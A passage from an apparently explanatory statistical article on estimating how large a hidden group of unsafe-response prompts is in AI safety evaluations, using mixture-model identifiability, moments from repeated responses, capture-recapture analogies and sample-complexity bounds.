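The ratio f₁/f₀ is lowest at level 1, where it is 1/3, so the smallest share compatible with the data is 3% × (1 − 1/3) = 2%. Of 10,000 prompts, 300 belong to the failing group, and 90 of these score 1. Those 90 and ten failing prompts from the higher levels together have the scores expected from a random sample of 100 ordinary prompts. The analyst can therefore be sure only that the failing group contains at least 200 prompts.

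The analyst sees only the f₀ and f columns. Each of the following failing groups would produce the same f:

| Assumed w | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 29.25% | 44.75% |
| 3% (true) | 30% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 10% | 72% | 6.5% | 5.1% | 7.05% | 9.35% |

A small group of prompts that never get the lowest score would look exactly like a group five times as large whose prompts usually get it. Scoring several responses to each prompt narrows the gap between w₀ and w, because few failing prompts produce a harmless response every time.

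Overlap between the groups doesn't by itself create a gap. If ordinary scores follow N(0, 1) and failing scores follow N(2, 1), the two curves overlap heavily, but the ratio f₁/f₀ equals e^(2x − 2), which approaches zero as the score falls. No part of the failing group can then pass as background, and w₀ equals w. A gap appears when the failing scores vary more than the ordinary ones. Patra and Sen treat this case too, although with a misprint in the exponent. With standard deviations σ₀ < σ₁, minimising the ratio of the two densities gives

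w₀ = w [1 − (σ₀/σ₁) exp(−(μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₁² − σ₀²)))]

If the failing scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, only 2.2 percentage points of a true 3% share are identifiable. The full 3% is identifiable if the analyst also assumes that f₁ is normal.

### Estimating the smallest compatible share

In a finite sample, random variation will push the lowest estimated value of f/f₀ below the true minimum, so an analyst can't simply read w₀ off a histogram. Patra and Sen use cumulative distributions, which give the share of scores at or below each value x. Their method has four steps.

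1. For a candidate share v, subtract the background from the data: [F_N(x) − (1 − v)F₀(x)]/v. Here F_N is the cumulative distribution of the N observed scores and F₀ is that of the background.
2. Find the valid cumulative distribution closest to the result. A valid one never falls as x increases and stays between 0 and 1. If v is too small, the subtraction removes too much background and the result breaks these rules.
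3. Measure the root-mean-square distance between the two curves at the observed scores, and multiply it by v.
4. Estimate w₀ as the smallest v for which this product is no more than c/√N.

The constant c sets how much misfit the analyst attributes to chance. The estimate converges to w₀ if c grows with the sample size N, but more slowly than √N. Patra and Sen suggest choosing c by cross-validation or setting it to 0.1 ln(ln N), which is about 0.21 for 5,000 scores. They also propose a version without such a constant, in which the analyst plots the product from step 3 against v and looks for the "elbow" where the curve stops falling steeply. This version can give a wrong estimate when the failing distribution has several peaks.

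In one simulation with 5,000 scores, w₀ equaled the true share. With c set by the formula, the estimates averaged 1.3% for a true share of 1% and 3.0% for a true share of 3%. The typical error was about one percentage point in both cases, which is tolerable for a share of 3% but as large as the share itself at 1%. Another simulation used 50,000 scores and a true share of 3%, of which only two thirds was detectable, as in the five-level example. The three versions of the method gave average estimates from 1.4% to 1.8%, close to the w₀ of 2% but well short of 3%.

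### A lower bound for any continuous distribution

A different choice of c turns the estimate into a lower confidence bound. F_N differs from the true distribution F by chance, so c is set such that the root-mean-square distance between them is below c/√N in 95% of samples. For continuous scores, this value of c does not depend on the shapes of f₀ and f₁, and with about 500 or more scores it is close to 0.68.

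The resulting bound is at or below w₀ in at least 95% of samples. At v = w₀, subtracting the background from the true F gives a valid distribution, so any misfit in the sample comes from the difference between F_N and F. In 95% of samples, this misfit is too small for the method to reject w₀, so the smallest v it accepts is at most w₀. Since w is at least w₀, the result is also a valid lower bound on the group's true size. If there is no failing group, the bound is zero in 95% of samples.

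Patra and Sen obtained a lower bound of 5% and an elbow estimate of 8.8% for the share of active genes in Efron's prostate cancer data. Efron's fitted model gave 7%. The lower bound is the safest of the three numbers because it doesn't require a model of how the active genes behave.

The constant 0.68 is not valid for a five-level score, because many prompts have equal scores and the right value then depends on the unknown distribution. But a simpler bound is available, of the kind used in two older methods with which Patra and Sen compared their own. Choose a set of levels A in advance. At most, all failing prompts score in A, so P(A) ≤ (1 − w)P₀(A) + w. Rearranging gives

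w ≥ [P(A) − P₀(A)] / [1 − P₀(A)]

where P(A) is the share of all prompts that score in A and P₀(A) is the share of ordinary prompts that do. The analyst then replaces P(A) with its lower confidence limit.

In the five-level example, taking levels 2 to 5 as A gives a lower bound of 2% with unlimited data, while levels 4 and 5 give 1.5%. In a small sample, levels 4 and 5 can give the higher bound, because fewer ordinary prompts fall in those levels and their number varies less by chance. If the observed shares match the true ones, 1,000 prompts give 95% lower bounds of about 0.1% from levels 2 to 5 and 0.5% from levels 4 and 5. With 10,000 prompts, the bounds are 1.4% and 1.2%.

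All these methods treat the background as exact, and Patra and Sen left the case of an estimated background to later work. The estimate of w₀ is very sensitive to errors in f₀, because overestimating the background in a single region is enough to create an apparent group. In the earlier example with no failing group, ordinary scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of the assumed 1. The true density at a score of 0 is then only 91% of the assumed one, so w₀ comes out at 9%. With a large enough sample, the lower bound would also approach 9%. A trusted set of ordinary prompts must therefore be large and resemble the ordinary prompts in the evaluation.

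### Why an upper bound needs another assumption

No method can give a useful upper bound on w from the scores and f₀ alone. Every share from w₀ to 1 can produce the same distribution of scores, so an upper limit below 100% would be wrong for some failing group that the data can't rule out. Patra and Sen called finding an upper confidence limit for w₀ hard and left the problem open, but solving it would not give an upper limit for w.

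An evaluator can obtain an upper bound by stating more precisely what counts as a failing group. In the five-level example, suppose that at most a share q of failing prompts score 1. The share of all prompts at level 1, 88.2%, is then at most 0.90(1 − w) + qw, which gives

w ≤ 0.018 / (0.90 − q)

If at most half of the failing prompts score 1 (q = 0.50), w lies between 2% and 4.5%. The upper limit falls to 3%, the true value of w, with q = 0.30 and rises to 10% with q = 0.72. It reaches 100% as q approaches 90%, the share of ordinary prompts that score 1. The scores are compatible with all of these values of q, so q has to come from a definition or from other evidence.

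Shen and colleagues show that assumptions about the mean and variance of failing scores can determine w completely. They assume that the mean of the failing scores lies on a known side of the background mean and that their variance is a known function of their mean. If the variance divided by the distance between the two means always increases with the failing mean, only one w fits.

Suppose ordinary scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and 3% of prompts have failing scores with mean 2 and variance 1. A group of 6% would fit equally well if half of its scores were distributed like ordinary scores, which would give the group mean 1 and variance 2. But if evaluators know the variance of failing scores is a quarter of their squared mean, a group with mean 1 must have variance 0.25, which rules out the 6% group. Evaluators could learn such a rule only from failing prompts they had already found,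 and the prompts that are easiest to find may not be typical of the group.

### When only the general shape of the background is known

*Extending the Patra–Sen Approach to Estimating the Background Component* (Arias-Castro and Jiang, 2021) doesn't require the analyst to know f₀ exactly. The analyst assumes only that the background has a certain kind of shape, and the method finds the largest part of f with that shape. The remainder is again the smallest share that can't be background.

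If the background is symmetric around zero, its largest possible density at x is the smaller of f(x) and f(−x). If its density decreases as x rises from zero, the largest possible density at x is the lowest value of f between 0 and x. A third case is a log-concave background, meaning the logarithm of its density is a concave curve. Normal, exponential and uniform distributions are all log-concave. Finding the largest log-concave part requires numerical optimisation, and several backgrounds may be equally large.

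The weaker assumptions can hide most of a group. Arias-Castro and Jiang calculated the smallest compatible share for mixtures in which 15% of the scores did not come from the background:

| Assumption about the background | Position of the other 15% | Smallest compatible share |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric around 0 | 10% near 2.5 and 5% near −2.5 | 5% |
| Decreasing from 0 | Near 5 | 8% |
| Log-concave | Near 3 | 7% |

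In the symmetric case, the 5% on the left and an equal share on the right are symmetric together, so both can be part of the background. In the decreasing case, the background can stay level beneath the peak near 5 instead of falling towards zero, so it includes about half of the group.

Assuming only a decreasing background can leave a failing group undetected, even in severity ratings, where the assumption seems natural because more serious failures are usually rarer. In the five-level example, the shares for all prompts are 88.2%, 5.15%, 3.21%, 2.055% and 1.385%. Because these shares decrease from level to level, the whole distribution can pass as background and w₀ is zero. An analyst who made only this assumption would have no evidence that the failing group exists, although it accounts for almost two thirds of the prompts at level 5.

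Arias-Castro and Jiang applied the methods of Patra and Sen to the prostate cancer genes with a fully known background and got estimates of 6% to 7%. Assuming only that the background was symmetric reduced the estimate to 2.3%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 21%. Some genes were more active in the patients and others less active, so part of the signal was also symmetric.

The intervals are wide in small samples. Arias-Castro and Jiang simulated samples of 1,000 scores from symmetric and from decreasing backgrounds, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Every interval for the smallest compatible share included zero, even when 15% of the scores came from another group. The interval was much narrower for a far larger dataset, US coronavirus cases after January 8, 2021, when infections were falling. They estimated that 3.3% of those cases did not fit a steady decline, with an interval from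 3.2% to 4.5%.

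## What repeated responses to the same prompt reveal

An analyst with one score per prompt must assume something about the shapes of the component distributions. With scores for several responses to each prompt, the analyst can assume less, because a prompt stays in the same group across responses.

Suppose a judge marks responses as safe or unsafe, and evaluators draw 10,000 prompts at random from a large stock. Perhaps 1% of the prompts in the stock always produce an unsafe response and the rest never do, or perhaps every prompt produces one 1% of the time. Evaluators can't distinguish these cases with one response per prompt, because they would see about 100 unsafe responses either way. With two responses per prompt, about 100 prompts would produce two unsafe responses in the first case, but only about one would in the second.

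### Each response adds one moment

The kth moment of prompt risk r, written cₖ, is the average of rᵏ over all prompts. It is also the probability that k responses to a randomly chosen prompt are all unsafe. c₁ is the ordinary average score. If 1% of prompts always produce unsafe responses and the rest never do, every moment is 1%. If every prompt produces unsafe responses 1% of the time, c₁ is still 1%, but c₂ is 0.01% and c₃ is 0.0001%.

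For a prompt with risk r, the probability of exactly x unsafe responses among m independent ones is

P(x | r) = C(m, x) rˣ (1 − r)ᵐ⁻ˣ

where C(m, x) is the number of ways to choose x of the m responses. Multiplying this out gives powers of r no higher than rᵐ, so its average over all prompts depends only on the first m moments. With two responses, for example, the probabilities are:

- no unsafe response: 1 − 2c₁ + c₂
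- one unsafe response: 2(c₁ − c₂)
- two unsafe responses: c₂

Two distributions of prompt risk with the same first m moments produce the same distribution of data. As *Testing Random Effects for Binomial Data* (2025) points out, no statistical test can distinguish them.

The counts also determine all m moments. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives an unbiased estimator of cₖ. For each prompt, the estimator takes the share of possible sets of k responses in which all k are unsafe, then averages this share over all prompts. The share is C(x, k)/C(m, k) for a prompt with x unsafe responses. Raising each prompt's observed failure rate to the power k instead would overestimate cₖ, because chance variation adds to the spread. For a prompt with a risk of 10% and five responses, the squared failure rate averages 2.8%, while r² is 1%.

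Some benchmarks for AI agents already publish moments, though of success instead of failure. They report pass^k, the probability that k attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, estimated it from eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, pass^2 was 33% for Anthropic's Opus and 24% for Google's Gemini, while pass^8 was 24% for Opus and zero for Gemini. Opus's pass^k levelled off because it passed all eight attempts on six tasks, which Gemini did on none. A single success rate for each model would not have shown this difference.

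### Why K groups need 2K − 1 responses

A mixture of K pass/fail groups has 2K − 1 unknowns. Each response per prompt adds one moment, and so one equation, which means two groups need at least three responses per prompt and three groups need at least five. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, credit Teicher with proving that 2K − 1 responses are enough for binomial groups.

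The solution here is unique, although having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee this in general. Suppose that two mixtures, each with at most K groups, have the same first 2K − 1 moments. Together they contain at most 2K different risks. For each risk, subtract its weight in one mixture from its weight in the other. Because the moments agree, multiplying each difference by the value of any polynomial of degree 2K − 1 or less at that risk, and adding up the results, gives zero. Some polynomial of this kind is zero at every risk except one, because it needs only one factor for each of the other risks, of which there are at most 2K − 1. With this polynomial, only one term of the sum is left, and it must be zero, so the two mixtures give that risk the same weight. The same argument applies to every other risk, so the mixtures are identical.

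With 2K − 2 responses per prompt, there are too few to identify a mixture of K risks. For any 2K distinct risks in increasing order, there are weights of alternating sign that make the weighted sum of the values of any polynomial of degree 2K − 2 or less equal zero. The K risks with positive weights form one mixture and the K risks with negative weights form another, once the signs are dropped and each set of weights is scaled to sum to one. Both mixtures give the same distribution of responses.

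With two groups and three responses, we can solve the equations by hand. Both p₀ and p₁ satisfy the quadratic equation x² = sx − q, where s is their sum and q is their product. Averaging this equation over prompts gives c₂ = sc₁ − q. Multiplying it by x before averaging gives c₃ = sc₂ − qc₁. Therefore

s = (c₃ − c₁c₂) / (c₂ − c₁²)

q = sc₁ − c₂

The two solutions of the quadratic are p₀ and p₁, and w = (c₁ − p₀)/(p₁ − p₀). Blischke (1962), in *Moment Estimators for the Parameters of a Mixture of Two Binomial Distributions*, constructed moment estimators for this case and found that in large samples their precision approaches the best possible as the number of responses per prompt grows.

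### Two groups that differ 27-fold in size

Two responses per prompt provide c₁ and c₂ but not c₃. Suppose c₁ is 1% and c₂ is 0.1%. The table lists three of the two-group mixtures with these moments, and the number of prompts out of 10,000 that would show each result.

| Failing group (w) | p₁ | p₀ | 1 of 2 unsafe | 2 of 2 unsafe | 1 of 3 unsafe | 2 of 3 unsafe | 3 of 3 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
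| 10% | 10% | 0% | 180 | 10 | 243 | 27 | 1 |
| 0.37% | 50% | 0.82% | 180 | 10 | 254 | 16 | 4.7 |
| 0.092% | 100% | 0.91% | 180 | 10 | 268 | 2.5 | 9.2 |

With two responses per prompt, the mixtures look exactly the same. The failing group may be a tenth of all prompts, each failing one time in ten, or it may be 27 times smaller, with prompts that fail half the time. It may even be about 109 times smaller, with prompts that always fail. Every size in between also fits, according to the formula

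w = V / [V + (p₁ − c₁)²]

where V = c₂ − c₁² is the variance of prompt risk, here 0.0009. Smooth distributions fit too. One example is a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9, in which there are no groups at all.

A third response separates the mixtures, but only by a few prompts in 10,000. The 10% group produces about one triple failure and the 0.37% group about 4.7. In a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, the expected counts are 0.1 and 0.5, and most samples would contain none in either case. The estimate of w is also very sensitive to c₃. If c₁ and c₂ stay the same but the sample of 10,000 happens to contain two triple failures instead of one, the estimated size of the failing group falls from 10% to 2.3%.

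### Repeated scores on any scale

The rule also holds for scores other than pass or fail. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, proved that 2K − 1 independent scores per item determine any mixture of K groups, whatever the shape of each group's score distribution. They also proved that 2K − 2 scores are not always enough.

Repeated responses largely solve the problem of not knowing the shape of each group's rating distribution. With three independent severity ratings per prompt, each from a new response, an analyst with unlimited prompts could determine both the size of the unsafe group and the full distribution of its ratings. Instead of assuming a shape for each distribution, the analyst must assume that there are only two groups and that all prompts within a group have the same distribution of ratings.

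Scoring responses on a finer scale can reduce the number needed per prompt. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher show that if every k of the K components are linearly independent, m responses are enough when (k − 1)m is at least 2K − 1. Pass/fail scores have two possible values, so k can't exceed 2 and the condition still requires 2K − 1 responses. With a five-level rating, up to five components can be linearly independent. If all five components of a five-group mixture are, three ratings per prompt are enough, compared with nine pass/fail scores.

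### If the number of groups is unknown

The 2K − 1 rule guarantees only that no other mixture of K or fewer groups fits the data, so a mixture with more groups could still fit. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher summarise results showing that one more response, for 2K in total, rules out every other finite mixture. For two pass/fail groups, this is because the average of (r − p₀)²(r − p₁)² is zero only if every prompt has a risk of exactly p₀ or p₁. This polynomial has degree four, so four moments are enough to calculate its average.

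Real prompts are unlikely to fall at exactly two levels of risk. An analyst can avoid assuming a number of groups by trying to estimate the whole distribution of risk across prompts. Tian and colleagues measured the error of such estimates by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average change in risk per prompt that would turn one distribution into the other. Moving 1% of prompts from a risk of 1 to a risk of 0 gives a distance of 0.01, and so does raising every prompt's risk by one percentage point.

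Tian and colleagues proved that with m responses per prompt, no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4m), however many prompts there are. For every m, there are two distributions of risk that have the same first m moments but are more than 1/(2m) apart. No method can tell them apart from the data, so any estimate must have an average error of at least half that distance for one of them. Their method comes within π/m of the truth if there are enough prompts, but the number required grows exponentially with m. The error of a simple histogram of observed failure rates shrinks only as 1/√m.

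Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, studied a method that is easier to use. It searches all distributions of risk for one that maximises the likelihood. Its error is of order 1/m when m is at most roughly log N, and of order 1/√(m log N) over a range of larger m. No method can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor. They also note that many distributions can reach the same maximum. So even if a program returns one with a separate spike at high risk, another without the spike may fit equally well.

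These worst-case results cover all distributions of risk, including those spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, and many particular cases are much easier. Suppose 1% of prompts always fail. Overlooking this group would be an error of 0.01. The bound 1/(4m) is larger than that for fewer than 25 responses per prompt, so no general guarantee could rule out the mistake. But if the other prompts never fail, two responses to the same prompt always agree. With unlimited prompts, this agreement alone would prove that every risk is 0 or 1, and the average risk would then give the size of the group.

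Even an estimate with a small earth mover's distance from the true distribution can be badly wrong about w, the group's size. The mixtures with groups of 10% and 0.37% differ in w by a factor of 27 but are only 0.018 apart, far less than the worst-case bound of 0.125 for two responses. If the average risk is 1%, any two possible distributions are at most 0.02 apart, because each is within 0.01 of a population that never fails.

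Tian and colleagues also tested their method on 25,156 airline flights, each with at least 50 records of whether it left on time. With six or ten records per flight, the method closely reproduced the distribution of delay probabilities in the full data. This shows that typical problems can be much easier than the worst case. However, the estimated size of a 1% group could still have a large relative error even when the overall distribution matches closely.

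Lee and Kennedy (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters*, asked how much it helps to assume that the density of risks is smooth. When m, the number of responses per prompt, is small, an error of order m⁻ˢ remains however many prompts there are, where s measures the smoothness. If s = 2, doubling m cuts this error to about a quarter. The assumption has limited use in finding a failing group, because it rules out a group of prompts that all have the same risk. Their result also concerns the density at risks away from 0 and 1, whereas most prompts in a safety evaluation have risks near 0.

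### The share of prompts that never fail

No finite number of responses can confirm that any prompt has exactly zero risk. A prompt with a one-in-a-billion risk would almost certainly produce only safe responses in any realistic evaluation. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) notes that prompts with no observed failures can have different risks. Even a prompt with a 1% risk has an 82% chance of producing no failures in 20 responses.

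Repeated responses do limit how large the never-failing share can be. The share of prompts with a risk above zero is at least c₁²/c₂, because c₁² can't exceed c₂ times that share. If c₁ is 1% and c₂ is 0.1%, at least 10% of prompts have a risk above zero, so the never-failing share can be anything from 0% to 90%. The table above has examples of both extremes.

If the background never fails, two responses per prompt are enough to estimate the failing group's size, w = c₁²/c₂, and its failure rate, p₁ = c₂/c₁. That assumption can be badly wrong even for a well-behaved model, where it seems plausible. If 0.37% of prompts fail half the time and the rest fail 0.82% of the time, the analyst will estimate that the failing group makes up 10% of prompts.

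Biologists face the same problem when they estimate the size of an animal population by trapping on several occasions. Each animal corresponds to a prompt that can fail, each occasion to a response, and each capture to an unsafe response. Animals that never enter a trap leave no record. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) shows that reasonable models can predict nearly identical captures from populations of very different sizes.

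The difficulty remains even if every animal has some minimum chance of being caught. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gave an example with six trapping occasions in which every animal had at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once. In one version, the capture probabilities were spread evenly from 0.9% to 76%. In the other, they took only three values, between 16% and 69%. Both versions produced exactly the same distribution of captures, but for every 100 animals caught, the even spread implied 22 uncaught animals and the three values implied 15. With six responses per prompt, if 100 prompts failed at least once, there could be 22 or 15 others that can fail but didn't. Evaluators know the total number of prompts, but this doesn't help, because the remaining prompts may never fail.

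Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied that the population size is identifiable if the analyst assumes a suitable family of distributions. For K groups of catchable animals, this takes 2K capture occasions, one more than the usual rule requires, because biologists can't count the animals they never caught. In a response published with the article, Link objected that analysts can't tell from the data which family is right. With four occasions, one mixture of two groups and one beta distribution produce captures in exactly the same proportions, but the beta distribution implies a population 50% larger. Link's objection matters more than the identifiability result for safety evaluations, where no theory favours one family over another.

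A lower bound does not require choosing a family of distributions. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012) showed in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* that one kind of estimate of the uncaught share converges to the highest lower bound the data can support. With two responses per prompt, the corresponding lower bound on the share of prompts that can fail is c₁²/c₂.

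Evaluators can also get an upper bound on the share of prompts with a risk of at least d. Such a prompt has a probability of at least 1 − (1 − d)ᵐ of failing at least once in m responses. The share of these prompts is therefore at most the share of all prompts that fail at least once, divided by 1 − (1 − d)ᵐ. If 2% of prompts fail at least once in 20 responses, at most about 2.3% can have a risk of 10% or more, apart from sampling error.

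### Different measurements of the same prompt

Evaluators can also measure each prompt in several ways instead of repeating one test. They could test the request as written, in translation, and with tools available to the model. The failure probabilities may differ between tests, which adds unknowns but also makes the data more informative.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, proved that three measurements are generically enough for K groups if each has at least K possible values. "Generically" means that the exceptions make up a negligible part of all possible parameter values, as a line does of a plane. Two measurements are not enough. For pass/fail tests, 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 measurements are generically enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives three tests for two groups, five for four and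 seven for eight. Repeating a single test would take three, seven and 15 responses for the same numbers of groups.

For two groups and three pass/fail tests, the covariances between tests show how this works. If dⱼ is the difference between the two groups' failure probabilities on test j, the covariance between tests j and k is

Cⱼₖ = w(1 − w) dⱼ dₖ

Now multiply together each prompt's deviations from the average on all three tests. The average of this product is T = w(1 − w)(1 − 2w) d₁d₂d₃. The unknown differences cancel in the ratio

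T² / (C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃) = (1 − 2w)² / [w(1 − w)]

which depends only on w. It equals about 97 for a group of 1% and 7.1 for a group of 10%. If one test has the same failure probability in both groups, both sides of the fraction on the left are zero and w can't be calculated.

Such exceptions are not always rare in practice. Tahmasebi, Motahari and Maddah-Ali (2018), in *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures*, note that in population genetics many measurements have the same distribution in every group. They proved that for K groups, 2K − 1 pass/fail measurements are always enough if every group has a different failure probability on each measurement, and that fewer are sometimes not enough. An evaluator who can't be sure that every test separates the groups needs extra tests.

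The measurements must also be conditionally independent, meaning that among prompts in the same group, the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of another. This can easily be false. If requests about weapons fail more often than other requests on all three tests, the results will be correlated within a group that contains both kinds, and the formula will wrongly attribute this correlation to the difference between the two groups.

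Repeating a single test requires a weaker assumption. The moments are valid if responses are independent given the prompt, even if every prompt has a different risk. Interpreting the moments as K groups also requires the prompts within each group to have equal risk.

### When repeated responses are not independent

A language model normally makes new random choices for each response, so repeated responses to a fixed prompt are independent if nothing else connects them. The simplest way to break this independence is to copy responses. If a server stores each first response and returns it again as the second, both fail whenever the first does, and a 1% risk on every prompt looks like a group of 1% of prompts that always fail. Even if only one second response in 11 is a copy, 10,000 prompts with a 1% risk each will produce about 10 double failures instead of one. An analyst who assumed that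 prompts outside the unsafe group never fail would then estimate that the group contains 10% of prompts, even though every prompt has the same risk.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) checked for duplicated or batched outputs and found none. Each combination of model, prompt and temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are) had exactly 100 unique samples. At a temperature of zero, a model ideally gives the same response every time, so repeats add no information. Results at that temperature also don't measure the risk at the settings customers use.

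Repeated runs may not be independent, because an agent can leave changed files or saved notes that affect the next run, and a technical fault can affect several runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark that makes 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks and counts system errors as failed attempts. If an outage interrupts several attempts at the same task, that task will appear riskier than it is. Running the attempts in random order would spread the effect of an outage over many tasks. The model and its settings must also stay the same throughout. *Bank-World* states that its figures predict the results of new attempts only if attempts at a task are independent and identically distributed under a fixed configuration.

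Rewording a prompt between responses changes what the repeats measure. If evaluators draw a new random rewording for every response, the responses can still be independent, but the risk is an average over all the rewordings. If they use one rewording for several responses, those responses share a risk that the others don't. A judge can link responses in a similar way by repeating the same mistake on every response to a prompt. The moments then describe the probability that the judge marks a response as unsafe, which may differ from the probability that it is unsafe.

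## How much data a rare, overlapping group needs

A group's size is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. A real sample can still leave that size almost unknown, because mixtures with very different values of w can produce nearly the same scores. Statisticians call such a quantity weakly identified.

Maroufy and Marriott (2015), in *Mixture Models*, give two reasons why a sample may not reveal a component. First, the component may be too small. If 1% of the prompts in a pool belong to the failing group, 37% of random samples of 100 prompts contain none of them. Second, the component may be too close to another one. Maroufy and Marriott drew one dataset from a mixture of five normal components and another from a mixture of ten. The components were close together and the two mixtures had equal lower moments, so the datasets had almost the same distribution.

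A moderately larger sample usually solves the first problem. Overlap can require far more data, and the amount depends on what the analyst already knows about the components.

### Two group sizes that look alike

Suppose that ordinary and failing scores are both normal with the same variance, and that the analyst knows neither this variance, nor the two means, nor w. Each score is then a normal draw, plus a shift d if the prompt belongs to the failing group. The cumulants of a distribution describe its shape. The first two are the mean and the variance, the third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth measures how heavy the tails are compared with those of a normal distribution. The cumulants of independent parts add up, and a normal distribution has none beyond the second. The third and fourth cumulants of the scores therefore come only from the hidden label:

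third cumulant = w(1 − w)(1 − 2w)d³

fourth cumulant = w(1 − w)[1 − 6w(1 − w)]d⁴

The mean and variance of all scores don't help by themselves, because an analyst can match them with many values of w by adjusting the background. The third cumulant alone doesn't help either, since a small group with a large shift can have the same one as a larger group with a smaller shift. The fourth is the first that can separate the two. Here is one such pair, in units of the first mixture's within-group standard deviation:

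| | 1% group | 8% group |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the group means (d) | 2 | 1.08 |
| Background mean | 0 | −0.066 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 1 | 0.977 |
| Mean of all scores | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Variance of all scores | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Third cumulant | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Fourth cumulant | 0.149 | 0.056 |

The fourth cumulants differ by 0.093. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error of a sample's fourth cumulant is 0.06 to 0.07, depending on which mixture is true, so the difference is less than two standard errors. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 0.2, roughly twice the difference.

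Small errors in the cumulants also cause large errors in w. For a rare group, w is roughly the fourth power of the third cumulant divided by the third power of the fourth cumulant, so overestimating the fourth cumulant by 10% lowers the estimate of w by about 25%. In a sample of 1,000 from the first mixture, the fourth cumulant comes out negative roughly a quarter of the time. Under this model, the true fourth cumulant is negative only if the smaller group contains more than 21% of prompts, so an analyst who relied on the cumulants in those samples would report a share above 21% when the true share was 1%.

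Maximum likelihood does better because it also uses the higher moments, which depend on the few most extreme scores. On average, 10,000 prompts produce 2.6 scores above 4 under the first mixture and 1.0 under the second. But even an analyst who knew that one of these two exact mixtures was true, and used the full likelihood to choose between them, would be wrong about one time in six with 10,000 prompts and nearly four times in ten with 1,000.

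### What each unknown costs

Large-sample theory gives the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate of w for any mixture. The next table applies it to a 1% group with a shift of 2.

| What the analyst knows | Standard error of w with 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a standard error of 0.25 points |
|---|---|---|
| The group of every prompt | 0.10 points | 1,600 |
| Both components exactly, but no labels | 0.25 points | 10,000 |
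| The background exactly, and that failing scores are normal with the same variance | 0.48 points | 37,000 |
| Only that both groups are normal with the same variance | 0.91 points | 130,000 |

In the last row, the standard error is almost as large as the share. The actual uncertainty is also lopsided, as the 8% mixture shows. A sample of this size can rule out much smaller groups more easily than somewhat larger ones with a smaller shift.

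A fitted curve may follow the histogram of scores almost perfectly while its two components are badly wrong. Wu and Yang (2018), in *Optimal estimation of Gaussian mixtures via denoised method of moments*, proved that when the variance is known, an analyst can estimate the density of all scores with an error of order 1/√N, however much the groups overlap. Four times the data therefore roughly halves this error, but estimates of the groups' sizes and means can improve far more slowly.

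### How the error shrinks in the worst case

In two example populations, scores are normal around their group means with a known variance of 1. In the first, half of the prompts have a mean of −0.1 and half have a mean of 0.1. In the second, four fifths have a mean of −0.05 and one fifth have a mean of 0.2. In both populations, the group means average 0 and have a variance of 0.01, but their third moment is 0 in the first and 0.0015 in the second. An estimate of the third moment from a million scores has a standard error of about 0.0024, which is larger than that difference, so a million scores can't reliably distinguish an even split from a split of four to one.

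Halving all the distances cuts the difference between the third moments to an eighth. The standard error must then also fall to an eighth, which takes 64 times as much data. Heinrich and Kahn (2015), in *Optimal rates for finite mixture estimation*, use a pair with these proportions to explain why no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than N^(−1/6) for every mixture of two groups, whereas the error of an ordinary average is of order N^(−1/2).

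With less knowledge about the variances, two mixtures can agree in more moments, and the worst case becomes worse:

| Variance within the groups | First moment in which similar mixtures must differ | Worst-case error | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and known | Third | N^(−1/6) | 64 times as much |
| Equal but unknown | Fourth | N^(−1/8) | 256 times as much |
| Different and unknown | Sixth | N^(−1/12) | 4,096 times as much |

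Wu and Yang proved the second rate and gave a practical method that achieves the first two. The third comes from Moritz Hardt and Eric Price. *Pair Correlation Factor and the Sample Complexity of Gaussian Mixtures* (Aryan, 2025) summarises their work. The rates are slower with more groups. For K groups, they are N^(−1/(4K−2)) if the analyst knows the common variance and N^(−1/(4K)) otherwise. Halving the worst-case error for three groups with a known variance therefore takes 1,024 times as much data.

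For two decades, statisticians used a more optimistic rate of N^(−1/4) for any number of groups, which Jiahua Chen published in 1995. Wang and Yang (2024) describe Chen's example in *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via Variational Approximation*. Two thirds of the items have a mean of −h, one third have a mean of 2h, and only h is unknown. The overall mean is zero for every h, so the first visible change is in the variance, which grows by 2h². If the variance within the groups is 1 and N is 10,000, the standard error of the sample variance is about 0.014, about the same as the increase at h = 0.08. Halving h divides the increase by four, so detecting it takes 16 times as much data.

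Heinrich and Kahn found the mistake in Chen's general upper bound. The proof did not account for mixtures in which several distinct groups move towards the same point. Chen's argument still holds when one of the two mixtures being compared stays fixed, but not when both can vary, as they do in a worst-case guarantee.

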